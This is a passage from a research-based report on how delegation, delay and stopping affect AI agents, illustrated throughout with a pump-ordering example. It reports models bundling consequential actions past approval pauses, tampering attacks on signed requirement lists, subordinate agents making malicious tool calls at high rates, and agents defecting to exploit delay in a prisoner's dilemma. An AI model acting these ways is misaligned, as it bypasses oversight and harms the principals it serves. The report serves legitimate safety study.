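Khan chose three tasks likely to produce the problem, and put the approval request on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on another. The counts therefore measure how often a model asked for the consequential action together with a harmless lookup. Whenever a model did so, the framework ran the action. If the approval request had guarded the consequential action, only the lookup would have run during the pause.

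The danger is greater when a model requests two consequential actions in the same reply. GPT-4o did this in all 500 runs of five tasks that Khan chose because they required two such actions, for example deploying software and notifying people about it. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, which Khan did not write, GPT-4o combined two changes in 9 of the 52 replies that contained a change needing approval. A Claude model never did so on those tasks. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary use.

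Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate a request, and it goes ahead only if the gate releases the action. The gate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, and it refuses:

- an action that someone has rejected;
- a repeat of an action that it has already released;
- anything from a run that someone has cancelled.

With the gate in place, no consequential action ran during the pause in the same 1,200 runs. The design should produce this result, since each action had to wait for the gate. The check added about a millisecond to each write, and the gate blocked no legitimate changes on τ-bench.

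Setting up the gate is the larger burden, because developers have to route every tool through it. A tool they miss can act without a check unless the operating system blocks it. If the gate is down, every action that depends on it has to wait. The gate holds only the actions that someone has marked as needing approval. In the pump example, it would still release the request to the warehouse unless the company had marked that as well. To stop everything, the company would have to cancel the run instead of rejecting the order. Even then, the gate cannot recall an action it has released, such as a payment the bank is already processing.

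Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to systems and is doing nothing. The article also recommends drills for teams of agents. A useful drill for the ordering agent would send the stop instruction while a tool was running and then check the supplier's records for new orders, because the agent's own report that it had stopped would not reveal an action that finished afterwards.

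### When stopping at once does harm

An immediate halt can do harm when it interrupts steps that need to be completed together. Suppose the purchasing agent is moving $60,000 from the company's reserve account to its purchasing account. If it stops after withdrawing the money but before depositing it, the money will be in neither account.

| Moment | Reserve account | Purchasing account | Total |
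|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| After the withdrawal | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| After the deposit | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

If the agent stops between the withdrawal and the deposit, $60,000 is in neither account. A *safe state* is one in which the agent can stop without causing this kind of damage. Here it is any state in which the two accounts total $100,000. After the withdrawal, the agent can reach a safe state by making the deposit or putting the money back.

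Munirathinam's standard for the halt notice allows for this. Under it, the agent should complete only the smallest step that leaves a safe state, and an unfinished task is no reason to continue. The experiments did not test the exception, because the server commands only read information and the agent could safely have stopped after any of them. Yue's agent also had no safety reason to continue, since it could have stopped between any two deletions.

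"Stop at the next safe state" is harder for an agent to follow than a plain halt. Someone has to decide in advance which states are safe, because an agent left to decide might count only the finished task as safe. The principal should also say whether the agent should go forward or back to reach one. If the company no longer wants to spend the money, the agent should return it to the reserve account. But if the bank takes days to reverse a withdrawal, it may be quicker to complete the transfer and move the money back later.

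The agent also needs a reliable record of what it has done. If the connection fails during the deposit, the agent has to ask the bank whether the money arrived before trying again.

A stop can also block the step that would make things safe. SoundGate refuses everything a run submits after it is cancelled. If the withdrawal and the deposit go through the gate as separate actions, cancelling the run between them blocks the deposit and also prevents the agent from putting the money back. Revoking the agent's credentials then would have the same effect. Khan's guarantees for the gate don't cover operations with several stages. The company could submit the whole transfer as one action, or give a separate clean-up program permission only to complete or reverse transfers.

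The principal also needs to know how long a stop can take. If the agent reads the message within one minute and its longest group of linked steps takes four minutes, it reaches a safe state within five. The five-minute limit no longer holds if the bank stops answering, so the agent needs a deadline after which it reports the half-finished transfer to a person.

It is better to make the unsafe period as short as possible. The agent can check the balances and account numbers before it withdraws anything, or it can use a bank function that makes both changes together, so that it cannot stop between them. If the agent is malfunctioning, the company may have to halt it at once and accept the half-finished transfer, because the agent may also make mistakes while cleaning up. A person or the clean-up program can then repair the accounts.

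## How instructions change when one agent hands a task to another

In the pump example, the ordering agent works from a message written by the purchasing agent, which may differ from what the company asked for. Suppose the company asked for 500 pumps of a particular model, to arrive at the main plant by the 20th, at no more than $130 each, and to be ordered only after the finance department had approved the purchase. The company also explained that the pumps were for a new cooling system. The purchasing agent then writes: "Order 500 pumps of this model for the main plant, to arrive by the 20th." The ordering agent now doesn't know about the price limit, the need for approval, or what the pumps are for.

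Agents often receive only a rewritten message. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), agents handle cases for a bank. A coordinating agent assigns work to subagents and sees only their written reports, not what they saw or did.

### Restrictions are easier to lose than facts

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed, such as times and decisions, and restrictions on certain information, such as "do not include in the final report". A language model scored each item 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was missing.

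| Model | Restrictions, no fixed word limit | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

In summaries limited to 25 words, the models left out between 25% and 39% of the restrictions but none of the facts. A larger model did no better, scoring 0.53 for restrictions and 0.98 for facts. Labelling the restrictions as instructions instead of context made little difference. A 25-word limit is severe, and the results in the first column look better than they otherwise would because some of those summaries followed an explicit instruction to keep the restrictions.

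A weakened restriction can be almost as bad as a missing one. Wang and colleagues gave a second agent messages that differed only in how they restricted a sensitive detail. With no restriction, GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail in 44 of 48 cases. It disclosed the detail in 35 cases with "use discretion", 6 with "please consider not disclosing", and 2 with a plain statement that the detail was confidential. These restrictions concern privacy, but the same may be true of spending limits. If a summary turns "order only after finance approves" into "keep finance in mind", the ordering agent may well order without approval.

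The ordering agent cannot detect the omission from the message alone, because the message would be the same if the company had never set a price limit. It could still ask whether there is a limit, since companies usually have one. Agents seldom show such caution unprompted. When the original conversation contained no restriction, only 3 of 40 handovers that Wang and colleagues reviewed added one.

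Reports travelling back to the principal can lose information too. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *Governance at the Boundary*, in which the loss of facts that mattered for policy rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when a coordinating agent relied on subagents. The model was mid-sized, with 32 billion parameters, and its prompts contained a bank's full policy manual.

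### Small losses over several handovers

If each of the six requirements has an independent 95% chance of surviving each handover, the chance that all six survive *n* handovers is 0.95^(6*n*).

| Handovers | A particular requirement survives | All six survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 74% |
| 2 | 90% | 54% |
| 3 | 86% | 40% |

This calculation assumes that losses are independent across requirements and handovers. But a very short summary is likely to lose several requirements at once. If all six were always kept or lost together, the chance of all six surviving three handovers would be 86% instead of 40%.

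Some requirements are also probably more likely to be lost than others. Suppose five of the six are facts with a 99% chance of surviving each handover, while the approval requirement has only a 75% chance. The average is still 95%, and all six survive three handovers 36% of the time, which is close to the first result. But the approval requirement survives only 42% of the time, so it accounts for most of the failures.

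Wang and colleagues tested chains of three handovers. When each agent received the whole previous message, the average score for restrictions fell only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance. When each agent recalled only part of the message from memory, the score fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first handover and the third. Disclosures did not rise steadily as restrictions were lost, because later agents sometimes lost the sensitive detail too.

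Handing over a task can still be worthwhile, because agents tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this against the drawbacks of a handover. Their model multiplies the chances of success at each step, as the calculation above does, though they acknowledge that real failures within a run are not independent. They measured both effects in ledger reconciliation, and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 transactions. The divided system did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They tested only one model on one task, and no ledger short enough to check the threshold.

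Small errors also build up in documents that agents edit repeatedly. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes tests in which models transformed a file and then reversed the transformation, with little human checking in between. The researchers measured how much of the file's content remained. Strong models lost roughly 19–34% of fidelity over 20 delegated iterations, which would be 1–2% per iteration at a steady rate. Python work lost less than 1% in total. These results are for document content, so they don't show how often instructions survive a handover.

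### A revision takes the same route

Tomašev and colleagues list a changed task and a cancelled task among the events that should make a chain of agents adjust its plans. But each agent can adjust only after it learns of the change or cancellation. The cut to 200 passed through two handovers, which left an exposure window of 25 minutes. A third handover that took 20 minutes would extend the window to 45 minutes. If each of the three handovers also had a 95% chance of preserving the change, those chances would multiply, and the ordering agent would learn of the cut 86% of the time.

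Waiting longer does not help if an agent has dropped the change. Resending a message helps when it fails to arrive. But if the purchasing agent received the change and passed on the wrong number, the ordering agent would acknowledge that number.

A message that contains only the new number also can't restore any of the other five requirements that were lost the first time. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the ordering agent has all six after three handovers is still 40%. If the company resends the whole request with the new number, each unchanged requirement has a second chance to reach the ordering agent. The chance of having all six then rises to about 77%, provided the losses in the two messages are independent and the ordering agent combines what it received.

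If the ordering agent combines the messages and the second one doesn't mention the price limit, the agent cannot tell whether the company dropped the limit or a summary left it out. The company therefore has to say explicitly when it withdraws a requirement. It should also state the new number in full, because an agent told to order "300 fewer" will get the right number only if it has the right old one.

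### Signed lists of requirements

One way to protect requirements is to keep agents from rewriting them unnoticed. Chen and colleagues tested a list with a *digital signature*, a code that lets the recipient check who signed the list and whether anyone has changed it since. The system works in four steps:

1. The first agent copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a rule that a program can check, such as "number = 500".
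2. Ordinary code discards any quotation that does not appear in the request, and signs the rest.
3. When the list arrives, code checks the signature.
4. Code checks the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the agent that made it gets one chance to correct it, and after that the system takes no action.

The main test used 48 invented requests about computer access, financial approvals and new suppliers. Each contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. Only the first agent read the request. Two others each worked on part of the task, and a fourth combined their proposals into a decision.

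The table shows the percentage of runs with Qwen3-8B, a small model, in which the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement. "Structured" means a list in a fixed format that nothing checks.

| What goes wrong | Free text | Structured | Structured, checked by a model | Unsigned list, checked by code | Signed list, checked by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5 | 56.2 | 18.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
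| A relay shortens the message | 75.0 | 56.2 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| A relay changes a requirement | 91.7 | 91.7 | 52.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| A tool falsely reports a revision | 75.0 | 64.6 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| A tool calls a requirement optional | 60.4 | 52.1 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Across the three attacks, the signed list reduced these unsafe decisions from 69.4% with the structured format to 9.0%. The signature itself made a difference only when a relay changed a requirement. Without it, the code faithfully checked the decision against the forged rule. With it, the code rejected every forged list, so the system made no unsafe decisions but also completed no tasks. (The runs used a simpler scheme with one shared key. A later replay with a separate key for each signing agent gave the same verdicts.)

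In the other rows, the improvement came from checking the decision, and largely from taking no action. Without an attack, the signed list and the structured format both produced a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, but the system with the signed list took no action in another 39.6%. Code caught 78.7% of the faulty first decisions made after a misleading tool result, while a language model given the same information caught 59.0%.

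The other two main models, which made few such mistakes to begin with, did not benefit when there was no attack. The last column of the next table shows results from tests in which the experimenters added one line to the request before the first agent read it. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it or told the agent to leave it out.

| Model | Structured, no attack | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, line added before signing |
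|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision in the last column came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. The signature proved which agent sent the list and that nobody had altered it, but not that the list matched what the user wanted. Mistakes in extracting the requirements mattered even without an attack. Qwen's usual mistake was to record a preference as a requirement, and it made no unsafe decisions when the experimenters gave it a correct list.

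Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing. The most effective one looks for words such as "must" or "only" and blocks signing if no item on the list covers the sentence containing them. Applied to the recorded runs, the checks blocked every unsafe decision that the added line had caused. They also blocked 45.8% of Qwen's ordinary requests, 11.1% of gpt-oss's and 22.2% of gemma's, though many of these would have led to an unsafe decision or no decision anyway. These results are a best case because some of the words the check looks for came from the attacks. The study did not test the largest current models.

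A signed list can also be stale. If the purchasing agent had signed a list with the number 500 at 09:00, the signature would still have been valid at 09:50.

### Instructions without their purpose

An agent that isn't given the reason for an instruction is also less able to judge whether to carry it out. *Delegated Misalignment* tests this with 49 harmful tasks and six models under three conditions. In the first, a single agent receives the task. In the second, a principal receives it and can pass instructions to a subordinate that uses the same model. In the third, the subordinate has simulated tools.

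| Model | Single agent complies fully | Subordinate carries out its instruction fully | Subordinate makes a malicious tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |

The middle column is hard to interpret, although the paper treats it as a measure of harm. When GPT-5 was the principal, it preserved the harmful purpose in only 2.0% of tasks, so many of the instructions its subordinate carried out may have been harmless by then. The tool calls are better evidence and suggest that delegation made DeepSeek considerably more dangerous.

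Unlike the single agents, the principals also worked under pressure, such as a deadline. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's middle figure fell from 77.6% to 46.9%, still above its rate as a single agent, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Warning the principal that it would be held responsible lowered DeepSeek's figure to 22.4% but raised GPT-5's to 53.1%. A safety prompt for the subordinate had little effect on either model.

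### When a delegate should question a request

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegates should sometimes challenge their instructions. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. Today's models generally comply with anything that does not clearly break a rule, so each agent in a long chain can pass on a slight misunderstanding without examining it. Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a permissible request is ambiguous enough in its context to justify questioning the principal or asking a human.

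Asking for missing details causes delay. Suppose that at 09:20 the ordering agent asks whether there is a price limit, and that messages travel up the chain as slowly as they travel down. If only the company can answer, the question arrives at 09:45 and the answer returns at 10:10, 20 minutes after the order would have gone out. If the purchasing agent has kept the original request, it can answer by 09:50, but it would not yet know about the cut to 200.

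In this case the longer wait would help, because the company could mention the new number in its reply. But if every agent questioned every request, the company would spend its time answering and its orders would go out late. A question is most useful when the answer could change a decision with serious consequences. The missing price limit could affect a $60,000 order, so it is worth asking about, but the ordering agent can word its email to the supplier without asking.

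### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it could catch in the pump order | What it would miss | Extra waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the original request | The missing price limit and approval | The cut to 200, unless someone forwards that too | None |
| Structured requirements | An order above the price limit | A limit that never reached the list | None |
| Reading back | The missing price limit and approval | A change after the company has replied | A round trip |
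| Version numbers | An old message that arrives after a newer one | A new version that has not arrived | None, unless the agent asks for the latest number |

Forwarding the original instructions is the simplest remedy. Chen and colleagues cite the MasDrift study, in which referring back to the original request at every call reduced unauthorised actions. But an agent that has the full text can still ignore part of it. When Wang and colleagues removed the handover and gave a single agent the original conversation with all its restrictions, GPT-5-mini disclosed the sensitive detail in 20 of 48 cases, and a larger model did so in 1 of 48. The original also includes requirements meant for other agents, and the forwarded copy becomes outdated as soon as the company revises the instructions.

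The results for Qwen suggest that structured requirements work best when ordinary code enforces them. The requirements also need to be correct. Wang and colleagues labeled each fact with a list of who was allowed to see it. GPT-5-mini disclosed information improperly in none of 48 cases when the lists were correct, but in 44 when the experimenters reversed the lists' meaning.

In *reading back*, the recipient restates the task and the sender compares the restatement with the original request. This can reveal an omission because the sender still has that request. If reading back caught four out of five losses, each requirement would have a 99% chance of surviving a handover, and all six would survive three handovers 83% of the time instead of 40%. These figures are only illustrative. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which a user confirms the important requirements before the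 code signs them, but they did not test it.

If the ordering agent reads its task back to the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent can catch details it left out, but not its own misreading of the company's request. Only the company can catch that, and its answer has to pass through the whole chain. Frequent requests for confirmation also train users to approve them without reading, as Bhatia and Neuman (2026) warn in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*.

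With version numbers, agents can tell the order in which messages were sent, which the other remedies do not show. The company could label its first request "version 1" and the cut "version 2", and each agent would copy the number into everything it sends. An agent with version 2 can then discard a late copy of version 1, and an agent that receives version 3 right after version 1 can tell that it missed one. However, an ordering agent that has only version 1 cannot tell that version 2 exists. It has to ask for the latest number and compare it with its own, which is much easier than comparing two requests.

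Chen and colleagues propose including a *hash* of the request, a short code computed from its text, in the signed message. A changed request produces a different hash, so an agent could see that a list belongs to another text. The agent could not tell from the hash which text is newer, so a hash cannot replace a version number.

For the pump order, a numbered list of requirements with the original request attached would be sensible. The ordering agent would read back only the terms that could cost the company a lot of money.

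### Handovers between organisations

Attaching the original request is harder when the next agent belongs to another organisation. If the company's agent forwarded the whole request to the supplier's agent, the supplier would learn that the company was willing to pay $130 per pump.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that some information cannot usefully cross such a boundary at all. Fixed limits on what an agent may do can travel with the task. An agent's judgment about what its user really wants is different, because nobody can observe the user's intention directly, so the judgment is only an estimate. Suppose the purchasing agent estimates a 90% chance that an order for 500 matches what the company wants, and sends this number to the supplier's agent. The conversation and reasoning behind it stay with the company. The supplier's agent then has three options:

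- It can trust the number without being able to check it.
- It can try to form its own estimate, although it lacks the company's original request.
- It can ask for the evidence, which would expose the company's private information.

They conclude that sending the number alone is worse than sending nothing if the recipient simply trusts it, because an agent that receives nothing knows it has to judge for itself. They recommend sending a summary of the evidence that does not reveal private details or, if that isn't possible, omitting the number. They conjecture more broadly that trust may be impossible to transfer between companies without the underlying data.

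One objection is that a supplier could learn from experience how reliable a customer's estimates are. If 90% of the orders with this rating went through without a return or complaint, the rating would seem informative. Bhatia and Neuman reply to a similar point that feedback shows what users tolerated, which may differ from what they wanted. Their reply is persuasive for vague requests, but less so for an order with a specific number, where a return is fairly good evidence of a mistake.

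The estimate also goes out of date. An estimate of 90% may have been reasonable at 09:00, but after the purchasing agent read about the cut at 09:40, it would have given a much lower figure. The supplier's agent would still have the old figure unless the purchasing agent sent a correction.

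## What delay does to agents that work together

When several agents work on one task, a revised instruction can reach one of them before it reaches another. They then act on different versions of the instruction, and the combined result can be worse than if none of them had received the revision.

### Two versions of one order

Suppose the company wants 500 pumps with an electronic controller for each. The purchasing agent assigns the pumps to one ordering agent and the controllers to another. At 09:00 the company asks for 230-volt equipment. At 09:30 it changes the request to 400 volts. Both agents place their orders at 09:50.

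| Pump agent works from | Controller agent works from | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| 230 volts | 230 volts | 500 working sets that use more electricity |
| 400 volts | 400 volts | 500 working sets, as it now wants |
| 400 volts | 230 volts | 500 pumps and 500 controllers that don't fit together |
| 230 volts | 400 volts | The same problem the other way round |

In the last two rows, each agent carries out its instruction correctly and truthfully reports success. Checking either order on its own would reveal nothing wrong, but the pumps and controllers have different voltages, which the company never asked for.

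If each agent independently has a probability *p* of learning of the change in time, the chance of a mismatch is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is zero when neither agent ever hears of changes, 50% when each hears of half of them, and 18% when each hears of 90%. Improving poor communication can therefore make mismatches more common before it makes them rarer. With four agents that each hear of 90% of changes, the chance that they end up on different versions is 34%. (If one slow relay delays the message to every agent, they will at least tend to be late together.)

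The two agents need to switch together or not at all, and the coordinated attack problem shows that no exchange of messages can guarantee this if messages may get lost. The company can still rule out a mismatch by having the agents only prepare their orders, after which the purchasing agent compares the voltages and submits both. Both orders might still be for 230 volts, but the equipment would work.

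Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many apparent communication failures between agents are conflicts of a kind database researchers have long studied. In one of their examples, one agent announces a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Language-model agents are especially prone to this because they may reason for seconds or minutes before an action that takes milliseconds, and other agents can change things several times during that reasoning.

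### Agents that change the same system

Agents can also interfere with each other when their instructions haven't changed, if one alters something that another has already read. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example on a live computer system. An update had put a faulty version of some software on three services. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, while another had to make a trial copy of one of them with the same software version.

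The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The copying agent then read the faulty version and copied it, about two seconds before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty software. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the repaired version.

Lyu and colleagues tested several ways of preventing such conflicts. Under *locking*, an agent using an item keeps others from changing it until the agent finishes. Under *restarting*, an agent starts over if something it read has changed. Under their own method, the system tells the agent what has changed, and the agent redoes only the affected work.

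| Method | Time for the trial copy and repair | Correct result | Average speed over ten pairs of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Restarting | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| Notice and repair | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Each pair of tasks ran ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly, but the experimenters designed every pair to conflict, so this rate is not typical of everyday use. In 5 of 100 runs with notices, the agent misjudged whether the change mattered. Everything ran on one server, so the results provide little evidence about notices that arrive late.

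A check made only when an agent writes a change can miss this kind of conflict. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) proposes accepting a change only if every file the agent has read is still current. This would catch an agent working from an outdated file, but the faulty software was still current when the agent copied it, so the copy would have passed. The agent would have needed a later notice to correct it.

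The notice comes too late for a payment or an email, which the system cannot undo. For these actions, CoAgent makes an agent wait until every agent ahead of it in a fixed sequence has finished. If the controller agent came after the pump agent, it could look up which pumps the company had bought and order controllers to match. The two agents could then no longer order at the same time, though.

Revocations are harder to handle because other agents may have copied information that the revoked permission allowed them to use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that none of the systems it discusses traces a revoked permission through every copy.

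### Late messages and missing updates

Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, compared delay with five other communication faults. Their agents are simulated robots that follow simple programmed rules, rather than language models doing office work. Four robots cooperate on a grid of 20 by 20 squares in three tasks:

- In *navigation*, a coordinator sends each robot a series of three destinations.
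- In *search*, a coordinator sends the robots to different zones to find 20 hidden targets.
- In *perception*, the robots combine what they see from different positions.

Navigation depends most on communication. The robots reached 96.7% of their destinations when messages worked perfectly and 3.6% when they received none. The table shows the percentage of destinations reached at the most severe level of each fault, when robots sent each message once.

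| Fault | Most severe level | Destinations reached |
|---|---|---|
| Late messages | 500 milliseconds late | 65.8% |
| Lost messages | 80% lost | 10.0% |
| Reduced capacity | No capacity left | 3.6% |
| Robots out of step | Up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% |
| Memory not refreshed | No refresh for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| Conflicting observations | 40% corrupted | Under 68% |

Late messages and memory that is not refreshed both leave a robot with old information. When messages are late, new ones still keep arriving, so a robot may head for an old destination but soon learns of the next one. A robot whose memory is not refreshed can't correct itself this way.

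The gap between 65.8% and 2.5% probably overstates the effect of this distinction. Bansal and Gangwani report that robots with unrefreshed memory lost their destinations and wandered at random, so the low score seems to reflect missing instructions as well as old ones. In the pump order, the corresponding failure would be an agent forgetting what to buy rather than confidently buying the old number.

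Sending every message twice helped when messages got lost. With 40% loss, it raised the share of destinations the robots reached from 55.0% to 86.1%. With 80% loss, the share rose from 10.0% to 21.9%, as there was still a 64% chance of losing both copies. When the 40% loss came in bursts, the share rose only from 58.3% to 68.3%, because a burst often destroyed both copies. Sending twice also needs twice the capacity. When the experimenters kept capacity fixed and shortened each message to fit, the robots reached only 34.2% of their destinations even without any losses.

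The other remedy gave older messages less weight, but it did not improve perception when memory was not refreshed. The robots scored 14.0 out of 100 at every weighting tested, while robots that did not communicate scored 95.8. The program combined the reports by keeping everything that any robot had detected, so one false report was enough to put an object on the shared map. Delegates that merge their lists of requirements this way would have a similar problem, because a requirement the company had withdrawn would return to the shared list if one agent still had it.

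Delay can also change which action is best. Dumnich and Wolfe (2025), in *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies*, analyse a game where a player chooses between a weapon that wins at once but only works at close range and a weaker one that works at any distance. If the opponent appears to be right beside the player and the information is current, the powerful weapon is best. If the information is always one move old, there is only a one in three chance that the opponent is still there, and the weaker weapon is better. The weaker weapon becomes the better choice when the chance of delay reaches 80%. An ordering agent whose instructions are often late might choose a slightly more expensive supplier that accepts changes after the order.

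### Why a second path helped

For language-model agents, the path a message takes can matter more than the model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks included shopping, website administration and software repair. The study used three models and three arrangements:

- In the *sequential* arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, whose findings go through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
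- In the *hierarchical* arrangement, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks its findings and decides.
- The *flat* arrangement is the sequential one with an additional direct path from the worker to the deciding agent.

When a fault occurred, the flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Most of this difference arose because the worker in the flat arrangement also sent its findings directly to the deciding agent. When the findings were lost on their way to the verifier, the deciding agent still had a copy, and the success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than in the sequential arrangement. When the fault occurred before the worker had its findings, the worker had nothing useful to send directly, and the difference was less than one point.

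The overall figures depend heavily on where the experimenters placed the faults. Five of the six types of fault in the main test affected the worker's findings, and none reached the extra path. In a smaller test where the fault reached every path, the flat arrangement failed in all 18 runs. Under the scoring rules, a run could fail for lack of supporting evidence even when its answer was correct. The result therefore supports having a second path that the same fault cannot reach, but it doesn't show that teams without a supervisor are generally more reliable.

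An agent that loses one result can also recover by requesting others, as happened in some website administration tasks. Of 110 such runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. Changing to the flat arrangement turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs into successes, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5%.

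Among the failures with complete records, all those caused by a missed deadline or undelivered findings produced a visible error and were noticed at the time. But when only part of the findings arrived, 76.2% of the failures went unnoticed, because the message looked normal and the next agent accepted it. When an old message replaced the current one, 10.0% went unnoticed.

For the voltage change, a useful second path would run directly from the company to both ordering agents, because a second message from the purchasing agent would not help if that agent had not yet read the change. Direct messages could create a new conflict if an ordering agent received "400 volts" from the company and then "230 volts" from the purchasing agent. The ordering agent would need version numbers to tell which instruction was current, and it would have to follow that one.

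Agents often do not act on such contradictions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. No human checked the model's judgments, so the exact counts are uncertain, but they are a reason to have ordinary code compare the version numbers.

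### Agents with goals of their own

Unlike the agents discussed so far, those in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) have a reason to work against one another. They play a version of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 5, so each has an incentive to exploit the other.

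The agents could change their choice every second for 60 seconds. A change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The delay was the same for both agents, and both knew about it. Their only goal was to maximise their own reward, and nothing in their instructions suggested exploiting the delay. The experimenters gave both a very agreeable, careless and anxious personality. They ran ten games at each delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and scored the last 20 seconds.

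Cooperation was most common without a delay. It fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other rose as cooperation fell and dropped as it recovered, while mutual defection hardly changed. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection," took this as a sign of patience, and defected again.

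Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the curve to two effects. Without a delay, an agent that defects can expect immediate retaliation, so it has little to gain. A moderate delay lets it benefit for a few seconds first, and the retaliation then sets off further rounds of defection. With a long delay, defecting is even more tempting, but each response takes so long that further rounds rarely follow.

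They tested this explanation with a simple program that usually copies its opponent's last choice and otherwise defects more often as the delay grows. It produced a similar curve, so the two effects are enough to create one, but this does not prove that they caused the language models' behaviour. The length of the game may also have contributed. With a 20-second delay, a defection and the response to it take 40 of the game's 60 seconds, so a longer game might have shown more retaliation and less recovery.

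The study is sometimes relevant to agents from different organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiating over a slow connection. However, both agents in the study had the same delay, so it does not show whether a fast agent would exploit a slower one. It is much less relevant to the pump and controller agents, which gain nothing by cheating each other. But the company could create a similar rivalry by giving them one budget and judging each only on its own purchases. The pump agent could then spend most of the money before the controller agent had time to object.

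Agents that share a goal can still struggle to coordinate. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of language-model agents scored about 6% on cooperative tasks in a simulated world. They did worse when two agents had to act at the same moment than when one could start something and another could finish it a little later.

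## What a delegate should do when it cannot reach its principal

Suppose the ordering agent loses contact with the company at 09:00, just after it receives the request for 500 pumps. At 09:50 it is ready to order and still cannot reach anyone. It can carry out the last instruction, wait until contact returns, or do what it thinks the company would now want.

### Three policies

Aviation offers a good argument for carrying out the last instruction. A pilot whose radio fails in cloud must normally keep to the route in the last clearance from air traffic control. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers then assume the pilot is following this rule. This lets them plan around an aircraft they cannot talk to. A pilot who improvised a different route would make that planning harder, even if the route was better.

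The rule also covers changes that controllers have announced but not yet made. If the pilot has no assigned route, the FAA requires the pilot to fly the route that controllers said to expect or, if they gave none, the route in the flight plan. A company could do the same by telling its agent at 09:00 that it might cut the order to 200 later in the morning.

Carrying out the last instruction looks foolish when the delegate can see that the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose the company's main plant burns down at 09:20, and the ordering agent reads about the fire in the news. An agent that only follows its last instruction would still order 500 pumps for the plant.

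Holding avoids that mistake. An unsent order can usually go out later, while a payment or a deletion may be impossible to undo. The agent also doesn't need to guess what the company wants, because it can ask when contact returns. But some situations get worse while a delegate waits. A pilot who circled until the radio worked again, for example, would run out of fuel.

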